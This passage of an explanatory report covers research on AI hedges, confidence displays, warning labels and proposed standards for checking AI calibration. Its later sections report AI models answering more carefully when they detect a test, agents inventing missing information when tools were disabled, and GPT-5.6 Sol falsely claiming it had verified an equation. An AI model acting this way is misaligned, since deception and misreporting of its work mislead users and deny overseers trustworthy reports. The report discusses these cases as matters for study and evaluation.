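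**Appropriate reliance** means accepting a system's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. A disclosure that makes people suspicious of every answer will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had people answer each question alone, then showed them an AI's advice and let them answer again. They counted only the cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, because otherwise there was nothing to decide. One of their measures is

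appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed.

A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. To see what the ratio adds to a simple measure of trust, suppose an assistant gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 76 of 80 (95%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 1.2 |
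| Alarming notice on every answer | 38 of 80 (47.5%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 1.2 |
| Hedges mostly on wrong answers | 72 of 80 (90%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 3.6 |

The alarming notice halves the number of errors that users accept, and users would report less trust in a survey. But they now reject 42 right answers instead of 4, and they are no better at telling right from wrong. The ratio can also mislead. Someone who accepted only 8 right answers and 1 wrong one would have a ratio of 2, although the assistant would be almost useless to them. Researchers therefore need to report both the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted.

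### Hedges in medical answers

In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to look up (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024). Everyone could search the web. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and a fourth had no AI. The researchers adapted the AI's answers from real Microsoft Copilot responses; four were right and four were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

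The table shows the share of final answers that were correct. The figures come from separate statistical models, so the last two columns don't average exactly to the first.

| Group | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

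First-person hedges raised participants' accuracy by about nine percentage points. The four-point gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Participants gave more correct answers when the AI was wrong and no fewer when it was right, which is what appropriate reliance requires. But on questions the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people who had not seen its answers.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether that answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, participants drew on their own web search for 34% of their answers when the AI's response was hedged, compared with 23% when it was not. The group was also about equally accurate on both kinds of response, so seeing an occasional hedge may have made people more careful throughout.

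Hedges should help more if they appear on the answers that people ought to doubt. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a test in which researchers put hedges on exactly the turns of a joint task where the AI was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the system's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 29 fell on wrong turns and 13 on correct ones, and they made no statistically significant difference. The usefulness of this kind of hedging is limited by how well the system's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

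### What readers think the model knows

Models often have better information about their accuracy than their prose conveys. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three older models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

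The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer in about 75% to 78% of randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer. When readers saw the models' usual explanations, their confidence was higher for the right answer in only about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

The researchers then had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Both the wording and the length strongly affected readers' confidence. Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a hedged answer with no explanation, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

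A hedge may have less effect when a long, fluent explanation follows it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes a test on trivia questions in which people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Yet participants in the medical experiment agreed with 73% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. The tasks were different, but the medical answers also came with explanations and links that could offset the hedge.

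Steyvers and colleagues also selected the cases in their data where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants estimated more accurately how likely the model's answers were to be correct, and their estimates better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answers, those answers were not correct more often. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

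This helps explain why hedges improved accuracy in the medical experiment. Participants could search the web, and those who relied on the web alone did better than those who had the unhedged AI. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps much less when no better source is available.

### Percentages, highlighting, links and refusals

Of the formats researchers have compared in these experiments, only first-person hedges clearly raised the accuracy of people's final answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, adapted the medical experiment to test three other displays on 192 people. The first was a bar showing a single percentage for the whole answer, and the second was a diagram that split the answer into claims, each with its own percentage. The third shaded individual words red where the model was less sure which word to use.

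| Display | Final answers correct | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| One percentage | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Percentage for each claim | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Shaded words | 64.8% | 73.0% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Shading words made people agree with the AI more often, even though the shading was meant as a warning. The diagram made people check less. They clicked on a source in 32% of cases, compared with 56% without any display, and also searched the web less. One participant explained that the AI had already summarized the key information.

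These results don't rule out that percentages could help. The percentages were ratings that GPT-4o mini, now an old model, gave its own answers, and such ratings tend to be too high. Each display also used a different method of estimating uncertainty, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the estimate's quality.

One weakness of highlighting is that it can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than facts. A model might assign similar probabilities to "large" and "big", then assign a high probability to a wrong date. Bo and colleagues tested highlighting on 400 people, using logic puzzles from the US law school admission test and photographs of jars in which people had to estimate the number of beans. On the puzzles, highlighting made people less likely to follow bad advice, but they also seemed less willing to follow good advice. On the bean estimates,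 it did not improve appropriate reliance.

The largest comparison of formats measured opinions instead of decisions. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were badly wrong, such as one that gave five times the correct starting dose of a blood pressure drug. Each screenshot had a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, sources with matching language, or none of these.

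On average, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. People evidently did not take the low-confidence signals literally, since an answer with a 30% chance of being right is more likely wrong than right. Participants also trusted percentages less than confidence labels, although most of the eight people the researchers interviewed beforehand had said they preferred numbers.

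The interviews suggest one reason such signals have little effect. Some people took "85% confidence" to mean the chance the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean the system had already double-checked. A confidence percentage, like a 30% chance of rain, needs to come with an explanation of what it refers to.

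Users can check an AI's answer against linked sources, but they often don't open the links. In the medical experiment of 2023, participants reported using the linked sources for roughly two-thirds of the questions but clicked on a link for only about a third. One participant said they assumed the answer was right if a link's title agreed with the AI. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which merely adding sources made people more confident in their answers. People who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, though some overreliance remained.

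Refusals to answer are hard to misread. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people rated refusals as 46 points less confident than definite answers, but rated made-up answers as only about 10 points less confident than genuine ones. They were therefore much better at recognizing refusals than made-up answers. When an assistant declines to answer, users can't rely too heavily on its answer, but they may go without one or find a worse one elsewhere.

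### Blanket notices

Most people already know that AI can make mistakes before they see a notice saying so. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*).

The researchers, from Google and the Ad Council, a nonprofit that produces public-service advertising, also asked people to mark the phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. "Verify the results" received about four likes for every dislike, while "AI can make mistakes" received about 1.5 likes per dislike. The researchers advise developers to avoid repeating vague warnings and to explain how to check an answer. The advice is sensible, but the survey measured only which phrases people liked. Respondents also liked "constantly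 improving", which doesn't help anyone judge an answer. Similarly, patients gave good ratings to drug leaflets even though many of them had missed the main warning.

Some evidence suggests that a fixed notice can help at first. Bo and colleagues attached to every piece of advice the same reminder to verify the information. In the logic puzzles, it was the only one of their three methods that improved appropriate reliance, even though it could not show which advice was wrong. Perhaps it made people reread the argument. It did not improve appropriate reliance in the jar task, and it did not significantly raise the accuracy of final answers in either task.

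Each participant saw that reminder only four times, but a regular user of an assistant may see a notice thousands of times. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a notice on every answer is a false alarm 19 times out of 20.

People may not notice a warning. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) compared two types of warnings about unreliable websites. When the warning appeared within a page, 13 of 20 people later said they did not realize they had seen a disinformation warning, and several had noticed an icon but not the text. They continued to the site on 33 of 40 occasions. When a full-page warning blocked the site, all 20 people noticed it, and they continued on only 18 of 40 occasions. But seven of them thought it was about a virus or some other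 threat and left without reading it.

The finding about unobtrusive warnings probably applies to chatbots, since the small print under a chat box is even easier to overlook. The success of the full-page warning is less likely to carry over. A browser can interrupt people when they open a suspect site because that rarely happens, but an assistant that blocked every answer would frustrate users, who would soon click through without reading. People who leave a suspect website can also choose another search result, while a chatbot user has to work out how to check the answer.

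There is no direct evidence on how repeated chatbot notices affect users. A study would need to follow the same users for weeks and measure whether they still see the notice and still check answers. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) suggests that people become blind to AI disclaimers, but this exploratory survey of 52 people did not vary how often they saw one. Its results also show why researchers shouldn't rely on what people say about how warnings affect them. Participants rated the influence of a bold disclaimer at 3.40 out of 5, but they still rated a disclaimer's influence at 3.12 when there was none.

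A more specific label can also change people's opinion of an assistant without much changing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people in which researchers labeled an assistant that tended to flatter its users. Labels that disclosed this tendency slightly lowered people's trust in the assistant but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. A label that only identified it as AI had no detectable effect compared with no label.

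### The appeal of a confident assistant

In the medical experiment, first-person hedges helped people most but also made them least willing to use the system. Participants rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.36 with impersonal hedges and 3.25 with no hedges. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal". A developer who chose a version by asking users which they would keep using would therefore reject the one that made them more accurate.

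Expressing confidence can cause a greater loss of trust when an answer turns out to be wrong. Ulmer and colleagues cite research on human speakers which found that confident people are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they prove wrong, while people who hedge keep trust better. Warren and colleagues found a similar pattern among AI users. When they revealed that an answer was wrong, trust fell by about 1.4 points on a five-point scale, and it fell more if the answer had carried a high-confidence signal.

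This penalty depends on users finding out, so commercial pressure is likely to favor confidence most strongly where errors are hardest to spot.

Displaying an AI's confidence can make decisions worse if the stated confidence is wrong. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that people accepted too much advice from an overconfident AI and too little from an underconfident one, and gained less from the AI's help in both cases. They struggled to notice that the confidence scores were wrong and trusted these systems about as much as a well-calibrated one.

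Confident errors can also lead people to make worse decisions about an AI's later answers. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people bet money on whether an AI's answers were right. Those who had seen confident wrong answers later bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for the others, and bet correctly 78% of the time instead of 89%. Models tend to be overconfident on hard questions, so a developer that showed their confidence percentages without correcting them could make users less able to benefit from the models' better answers.

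Hedges also slow people down. In the medical experiment, people with the impersonal version spent an average of 2.23 minutes on questions with a hedge and 1.84 minutes on those without. Many people use assistants to save time. One respondent to the survey by Kelley and colleagues skipped checking because "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". Someone interviewed by Warren and colleagues said they leave sources unread when in a rush. These are only self-reports. An experiment comparing hurried and unhurried users would show how much hedges still help people who are short of time.

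### What the experiments leave out

The assistants in both medical experiments were wrong half the time. This made it easy to compare how people reacted to right and wrong answers, but it greatly exaggerated the benefit of distrusting the AI. The 2023 results allow a rough correction. If people reacted to right and wrong answers as they did then, an AI without hedges would make them more accurate than having no AI once it was right more than about 75% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would get 83% of the questions right if it didn't hedge and 86% if it used first-person hedges, compared with 77% on their own.

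Hedging should be more selective when an assistant is more accurate. When the AI was wrong, an impersonal hedge raised participants' accuracy by 15.2 points, from 32.8% to 48.0%. When it was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy by 11.7 points, from 94.8% to 83.1%. Such a hedge therefore raises overall accuracy only if the answer has more than about a 43% chance of being wrong. It would lower accuracy by about nine points on answers that are 90% likely to be right. For first-person hedges, the break-even chance of error is between a quarter and a third. These figures come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error. They also count every mistake equally, so a hedge is worthwhile at a lower chance of error when the stakes are high.

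Participants also had little at stake. They answered questions about other people's hypothetical conditions, usually in a single session of less than half an hour. In the study by Bo and colleagues, they could earn at most 26 cents for good answers. A person with a frightening symptom might check much more carefully, or might seize on the answer they hoped for.

Months of use could change the results in either direction. Users who often learn whether answers were right, such as programmers who run the code an assistant writes, could learn how often it is wrong when it says "I'm not sure." People who ask about history or health rarely get such feedback and may stop noticing the phrase.

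## What would a checkable standard for AI answers contain?

A checkable standard would let someone other than the developer compare an assistant's stated confidence with how often it is right. Weather services can make this comparison because a rain forecast is about a defined event, a gauge shows within a day or two whether rain fell, and forecasters keep thousands of past forecasts. It is harder to agree on what counts as a claim in an AI answer, who should grade it, and which questions to use.

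Developers could start by reporting calibration on the tests they already run. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. Calculating it requires only a confidence figure and a mark of right or wrong for each answer, and most benchmarks can supply both.

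### What counts as a claim

A paragraph from an assistant can contain a dozen claims, unlike a rain forecast, which contains one. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) defines a claim as a single, checkable factual assertion that makes sense on its own. The sentence "*The Kentuckian*, Walter Matthau's first film, came out in 1955 and starred Burt Lancaster" contains three claims: that *The Kentuckian* was Matthau's first film, that it came out in 1955 and that it starred Lancaster.

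How testers split sentences into claims affects the result. If "Matthau was an actor" counts as a claim, the answer gains a correct claim that nobody asked for. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on long factual answers, it counted only claims relevant to the question, which would be a sensible rule for a standard.

Some claims have more than one meaning. "Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means highest above sea level, but not if it means largest by volume. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) suggests marking each reading separately and weighting it by how likely a listener is to understand the sentence that way. It also suggests having one process extract the claims and another mark them, so that all the markers judge the same claims.

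Each claim also needs a confidence level. Assistants state most claims without a hedge, and a standard that ignored unhedged claims would miss the most dangerous errors. The standard could treat a plain statement as a claim of, say, 95% confidence, and give each approved hedge a published range. The test should use the confidence users see, not the model's internal probabilities.

### Who decides what is correct, and when

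No instrument can directly measure whether a claim is true, so developers increasingly use another AI model to grade answers. For its GPT-5 tests, OpenAI used a grading model with web access and had people check some of the same claims. They agreed with the model 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did. But OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* puts the share of incorrect claims for one version of GPT-5 at 4.5%, and a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with an error rate that small.

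AI checkers can also raise false alarms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automatic checker flagged 606 apparent errors in answers about heart disease. Experts found that only 284 were real. Another 235 were the checker's mistakes, 50 came from differences between sources, and 37 came from a mismatch between versions of the guidelines. A developer that published the raw count would have reported more than twice as many errors as the experts confirmed.

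A practical arrangement would have an AI model mark every claim and experts mark a random sample, including claims the model had passed, to estimate how many errors it missed. The published record should give the rate of agreement between the model and the experts and list unverifiable claims separately. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports 85,022 claims, of which 5,540 were false and 2,189 were unverifiable. The error rate is 6.5% if only the false claims count as errors and 9.1% if the unverifiable ones do too.

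Markers should also judge an answer by what was true on the day the assistant gave it, because an answer that was correct in March can be wrong by June. To mark a forecast, they have to wait for the event. Evans and colleagues would also keep many judgments provisional, because a marker that treated today's consensus as final would penalize an assistant for correctly disagreeing with it.

AI answers about settled facts can be checked in almost the same way as weather forecasts, though less reliably. Many other AI answers are much harder to check.

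### Which questions to test

Weather services can check every forecast they issue, but AI assistants give far too many answers to check them all. A tester therefore needs a sample, and its questions should resemble the ones people ask.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.6, it reported factual accuracy only on a deliberately difficult sample of conversations in which users had flagged an error, and warned that these do not represent ordinary use. Difficult cases are useful for finding weaknesses, but users can't estimate from them how often to expect an error. Because the samples differ, the two sets of results also don't show whether everyday accuracy improved.

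Simulated users cost less than real ones but may give misleading results. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found significantly more hallucinations in conversations with real people, who tended to ask for specific things such as a web address, than in conversations with simulated users. The real users marked their own conversations, while outside annotators marked the simulated ones, so some of the difference may come from the marking.

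Real conversations are private, however. *K-FinHallu* (2026) describes a field test of a Korean financial assistant in which assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers for various faults. Specialists examined 434 of those and confirmed hallucinations in 224, which implies a rate of about 22% for all the answers. This two-stage method saves expert time, but the researchers could publish only the totals, so outsiders can't check the marking. An auditor working inside the developer's systems could check it without releasing the conversations. Evans and colleagues suggest searching a new system's first few hundred conversations for falsehoods, with users' consent, but users who consent may ask less sensitive questions than those who refuse.

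### Which subjects to report separately

Error rates vary widely by subject. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 400 real dialogues and found hallucinations in 41% of them. The rate was 60% both for questions about mathematics and for questions about dates and times.

A standard should set the list of subjects in advance, or a developer could merge a weak subject with a strong one to hide the weak result. The list should include subjects where errors cause serious harm, such as medicine, law and personal finance, even if few people ask about them.

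Each extra subject adds to the number of claims a tester must check. To measure the accuracy of claims stated with 80% confidence to within five percentage points, a tester needs about 250 of them. Ten subjects with three confidence levels each would therefore take about 7,500 claims. The true number is higher because errors cluster. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a small test of answers based on supplied documents, Gemini's faulty answers contained four hallucinations each on average. Fifty answers with five claims each therefore provide less information than 250 claims from separate answers. AI markers could easily check this many claims, but experts could check only a fraction of them.

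### How often to renew the results

A developer should repeat the test whenever it releases a new model or changes the default settings, because settings can affect the results. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with low reasoning effort and 0.117 with the standard amount, so a record for "GPT-5" that didn't mention the setting would be ambiguous. The developer should also repeat the test at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months, because facts and the web pages an assistant searches change over time.

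Old and new models can be compared only if they answer the same questions and are scored by the same grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones because OpenAI changes its tests and graders. The company also corrected some of the card's health results 19 days after publication because it had set up the test incorrectly. When OpenAI opened a public page for safety results in May 2025, it promised "a subset" of its results and periodic updates, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. A standard would specify which results a company should publish and when.

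Users also need to know that the system they are using is the one that was tested. Evans and colleagues knew of no general technical way to prove this remotely. They suggested occasional audits, and revoking a developer's certification if it deploys a different system.

### A worked example with 1,000 claims

Suppose a tester marks 1,000 claims by an assistant that uses three confidence levels. All the numbers in this example are invented.

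| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Share right | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 470 | 94% | 1 point too confident |
| 80% | 300 | 237 | 79% | 1 point too confident |
| 60% | 200 | 122 | 61% | 1 point too cautious |
| All | 1,000 | 829 | 82.9% | |

This is excellent calibration. The Brier score is 0.126, compared with 0.142 for an assistant that gave every claim 82.9% confidence. Suppose 200 of the claims were about medicine.

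| Stated confidence | Medicine: right | Share right | Other subjects: right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 78 of 100 | 78% | 392 of 400 | 98% |
| 80% | 36 of 60 | 60% | 201 of 240 | 84% |
| 60% | 16 of 40 | 40% | 106 of 160 | 66% |
| All | 130 of 200 | 65% | 699 of 800 | 87% |

In medicine, the assistant is too confident by 17 points at the highest confidence level and by 20 points at each of the others. A patient would expect a 95% claim to be wrong one time in twenty, but it is wrong more than one time in five. This doesn't show in the average because only a fifth of the claims are about medicine and the assistant is slightly too cautious about everything else. Its Brier score is 0.10 for other subjects but 0.24 for medicine, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by saying 50% every time.

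Chance is an unlikely explanation for these errors. If the assistant were well calibrated in medicine, its errors would seldom exceed about 4, 10 and 15 points at the three levels. If the test had included only 20 medical claims in total, the tester could not have ruled out chance.

### How a developer could game the figures

The easiest way to game the score is to add easy questions. If the assistant in the example also made 1,000 trivial claims with 99% confidence and got them all right, its Brier score would fall from 0.126 to 0.063. The skill score that weather services use to allow for dry climates wouldn't correct for this. Measured against a constant guess at the overall accuracy, skill would rise from 11% to 20%, because the assistant would get credit for telling trivial claims from difficult ones. Evans and colleagues warn of the same problem with any error rate that divides by the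 number of claims. To counter it, an outsider could draw the questions from real use and put the same ones to every assistant, though this costs money and requires access to private conversations.

Hedging every answer is less effective if the tester uses a proper scoring rule. Stating 60% confidence in all 1,000 claims would worsen the Brier score from 0.126 to 0.194. Vague wording, which also made some IPCC findings hard to refute, is harder to prevent. For example, the tester could require a date to the nearest year and mark anything vaguer as no answer. Someone must write and defend a rule like this for every question, and the test will cover fewer of the open-ended questions that people ask.

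A developer could also improve its assistant's score by having it decline whenever it is unsure. If the example assistant declined to make its 200 least confident claims, its accuracy would rise from 83% to 88% and its Brier score would improve to 0.098, but it would withhold 122 correct claims. The record should therefore include the share of questions declined, and the score should penalize refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a refusal on their four-option questions as a random guess with 25% confidence. Open questions have no equivalent chance of a correct guess, but a penalty of 0.25 per refusal, the same as for a claim made with 50% confidence, would bring the assistant's score back to 0.128, slightly worse than if it had answered.

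The drawback is that this penalty never rewards an assistant for declining to answer, even when the question is about the dose of a dangerous drug. A standard meant to make assistants decline below a certain confidence would instead need a scoring rule with a stated threshold. It would also need to separate lack of knowledge from other reasons for refusing, since many of the refusals in ConfidenceBench came from models that would not reproduce copyrighted text.

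An assistant can game any ranking based on calibration alone by giving every claim the same probability, close to its overall accuracy. If the assistant in the example gave every claim 83% confidence, its calibration error would be 0.1 points, lower than the one-point errors in the example. Publishing resolution and the Brier score would reveal this, but ordinary readers will find the record harder to follow.

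Evans and colleagues describe how an assistant could be perfectly calibrated while stating 90% confidence in ten claims, nine that it could tell were true and one that it could tell was false. The false claim could be the one that made a sale. To catch this, a tester has to look at the worst errors individually as well as the averages, which takes expert time and a judgment about which errors are serious.

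Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and answer more carefully than usual. This can happen without anyone intending it. Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, in *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, compare deliberate gaming to Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests. They recommend questions that resemble real use, secret test data and a published figure for how often the model seems to detect the test. They would also run tests on isolated computers so that the questions can't leak to the developer. The developer of a closed model would then have to let the model, its most valuable asset, run on a machine the developer can't monitor.

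OpenAI has tried making tests look more like ordinary use. It has a new model continue the start of a real conversation, then uses another model to look for misconduct, including "concealed uncertainty". This method predicted 10% less concealed uncertainty from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI checked its simulation of GPT-5.5 against that model's actual use, the estimated rates of misconduct were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations cancels some of that error, but perhaps not enough to make a 10% difference convincing.

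### Hard cases

#### Long answers

An answer can be unreliable even when each of its claims is reliable. If an answer makes ten claims, each 95% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. If errors tend to occur together, more answers are error-free, but the faulty ones contain more errors on average. A record should therefore give error rates for both claims and whole answers. OpenAI reported both rates for four models on ChatGPT conversations.

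| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column matters because a model can reduce its errors by saying less. GPT-5 main made about 16% fewer claims per answer than GPT-4o, so some of its improvement in whole answers probably came from brevity. A user may prefer the shorter answer, but should be able to tell whether a model makes fewer errors because it is more accurate or because it makes fewer claims.

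#### Contested and value-laden questions

Informed economists disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, so markers cannot simply grade "a higher minimum wage does not reduce employment" as right or wrong. Evans and colleagues would let an assistant take either side if it expressed suitable doubt, and would penalize only overconfidence. Markers could still check the assistant's claims about the dispute, such as what a survey of economists found. This approach to disputed facts is reasonable, but it encourages assistants to add caveats to everything, and it leaves markers to decide which questions are contested. Governments and companies would have strong motives to influence that decision.

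Pure value judgments, such as whether a tax is fair, have no outcome to compare with a probability. A developer should leave these judgments out of its calibration record and publish the share of answers it excluded, so that it can't hide errors by labeling them as value judgments.

#### Creative work

A poem makes no claims that a user would rely on, so it needs no confidence level. But requests often mix fiction with fact. Someone who asks for a short story set in Pompeii doesn't expect the characters to be real, but may expect the date of the eruption to be accurate. A workable rule is to grade only what the assistant presents as fact, including any historical notes it adds, though graders will sometimes disagree about where the fiction ends.

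#### Answers based on web search

When an assistant cites a source, a checker needs to establish both that the source supports the claim and that the claim is true, because an assistant can faithfully repeat an outdated guideline or give a correct figure that its source doesn't contain. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers based on supplied documents. The rate was 2 in 15 for Google's NotebookLM, which links its statements to passages in the documents, and 6 in 15 for ChatGPT. These samples are far too small to rank the products, but they show that access to the right documents doesn't prevent errors.

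Search results also change from day to day, so a tester can't repeat the test exactly without saving the pages the assistant read. The assistant might find the test's answers online. OpenAI reports some of its results both with and without web access, which helps distinguish what a model learned in training from what it can look up.

#### Agents that act

An AI agent that books a flight or edits a program may give no answer to grade, but it usually reports what it did. A tester can compare that report with a log of the agent's actions, which is often a better check than any available for ordinary facts. OpenAI gave models tasks that needed a web browser or other tool and then disabled the tool. Its o3 model responded deceptively 61% of the time, such as by inventing the missing information, and GPT-5 Thinking did so 11% of the time. More recently, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in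 a research draft during internal use that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not.

Agents could also state their chance of success before starting a task, as ChatGPT did with the open conjectures. Like a rain forecast, "There is an 80% chance that this change will pass the existing tests" refers to a defined event whose outcome is soon known.

However, calibration alone is of little help in deciding whether an agent should act. An agent that is 95% sure it has found the right file may reasonably open it, but should ask before deleting it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the usual calibration measures miss cases where an agent takes an action it rated improbable. A standard for agents would need to include a record of harmful actions and of how often the agent asked before acting.

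### What has come of three earlier proposals

#### Uncertainty estimates under the EU AI Act

*The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, 2024) argues that general-purpose models should have to estimate their own uncertainty and show it to users. It links these estimates to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For example, logging confidence would help with record-keeping, and human supervisors could use low confidence to identify which outputs to examine.

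The dilemma in the paper's title is that the Act could penalize developers for trying to make a model safer. The Act places stricter duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A standard method for estimating uncertainty, called an ensemble, trains about five copies of a model and treats disagreement among them as uncertainty. If each copy takes 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a developer would stay below the limit with one copy but exceed it with five.

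The dilemma applies to ensembles but not to methods that sample several answers from one finished model, because the limit counts only training. Developers of the largest models are above the limit anyway. It is also doubtful that an ensemble would be worth training, since disagreement among five tuned copies of Gemma was no better than guessing at identifying wrong answers. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova themselves stress that no method guarantees good estimates on unfamiliar inputs.

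The proposal has not become law, and the Act's accuracy duties do not require uncertainty estimates. The closest development is the voluntary ISO/IEC specification, which is still in preparation.

#### Performance cards in a public register

Buckley and colleagues propose a public register in which each AI system has a card with standard measurements for a particular use. Regulators in each country would choose the measurements, and a shared technical format would let a company reuse its results. One of their examples is a certificate that a language model's scientific references are 99% accurate.

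The proposal's optimism is based on car safety ratings. Manufacturers asked the testers to include anti-lock brakes because cars that had them would score better, and regulators later made the brakes compulsory. An AI developer with unusually good calibration would have the same reason to want calibration on the card. The analogy is weaker for buyers, because a crash rating applies to every driver of a car, while an assistant's error rate depends on what each user asks. The cards would also need to add calibration, since the proposal's detailed examples mostly concern discrimination in hiring.

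Buckley and colleagues compare the rules in seven jurisdictions, some of which have parts of this system but none of which has all of it. The EU is setting up a database of high-risk systems but has not specified standard measurements or automated tests for it. New York City requires annual outside audits of hiring software, with published figures on bias, but doesn't collect the figures in a form that makes products easy to compare.

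#### Institutions for judging truthfulness

Evans and colleagues propose that certifiers test AI systems before release and adjudicators rule on disputed statements afterwards. Both would look for "negligent falsehoods", statements that a contemporary AI system should have recognized as too likely to be false. Suppose an AI sales assistant claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one type. The claim would be negligent if most comparable assistants would have described the hat correctly or said they didn't know. The standard would rise automatically as AI systems improved.

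This approach can catch a single damaging falsehood that a calibration table would hide in an average. But if all the assistants in a market have the same incentive to exaggerate, comparing them with one another won't reveal the exaggeration, and the adjudicators might have to build their own assistant for comparison. Evans and colleagues also worry that a government could capture such a body and use it for censorship, so they want it to penalize only flagrant falsehoods.

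Developers have since adopted some of the methods. OpenAI extracts claims from answers, checks each one and reports an error rate, much as the proposal describes, but it also chooses the questions, runs the grader and decides what to publish. General assistants do not seem to have independent certifiers or adjudicators yet. The nearest equivalents are authorities such as the FTC, which can challenge an advertised accuracy figure but do not routinely check answers. Evans and colleagues recommended starting with experiments in a narrow field, where a mistake in the rules would do limited harm.

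## Should disclosure be compulsory, and who should set the rules?

In 2026, New York lawmakers voted to require a blanket notice for generative AI, but the governor vetoed the bill. The notice would have told users very little. There is a stronger case for requiring published accuracy figures, which would let people compare assistants, but such a requirement would be harder to specify and, in the United States, probably harder to defend in court.

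### New York's vetoed notice

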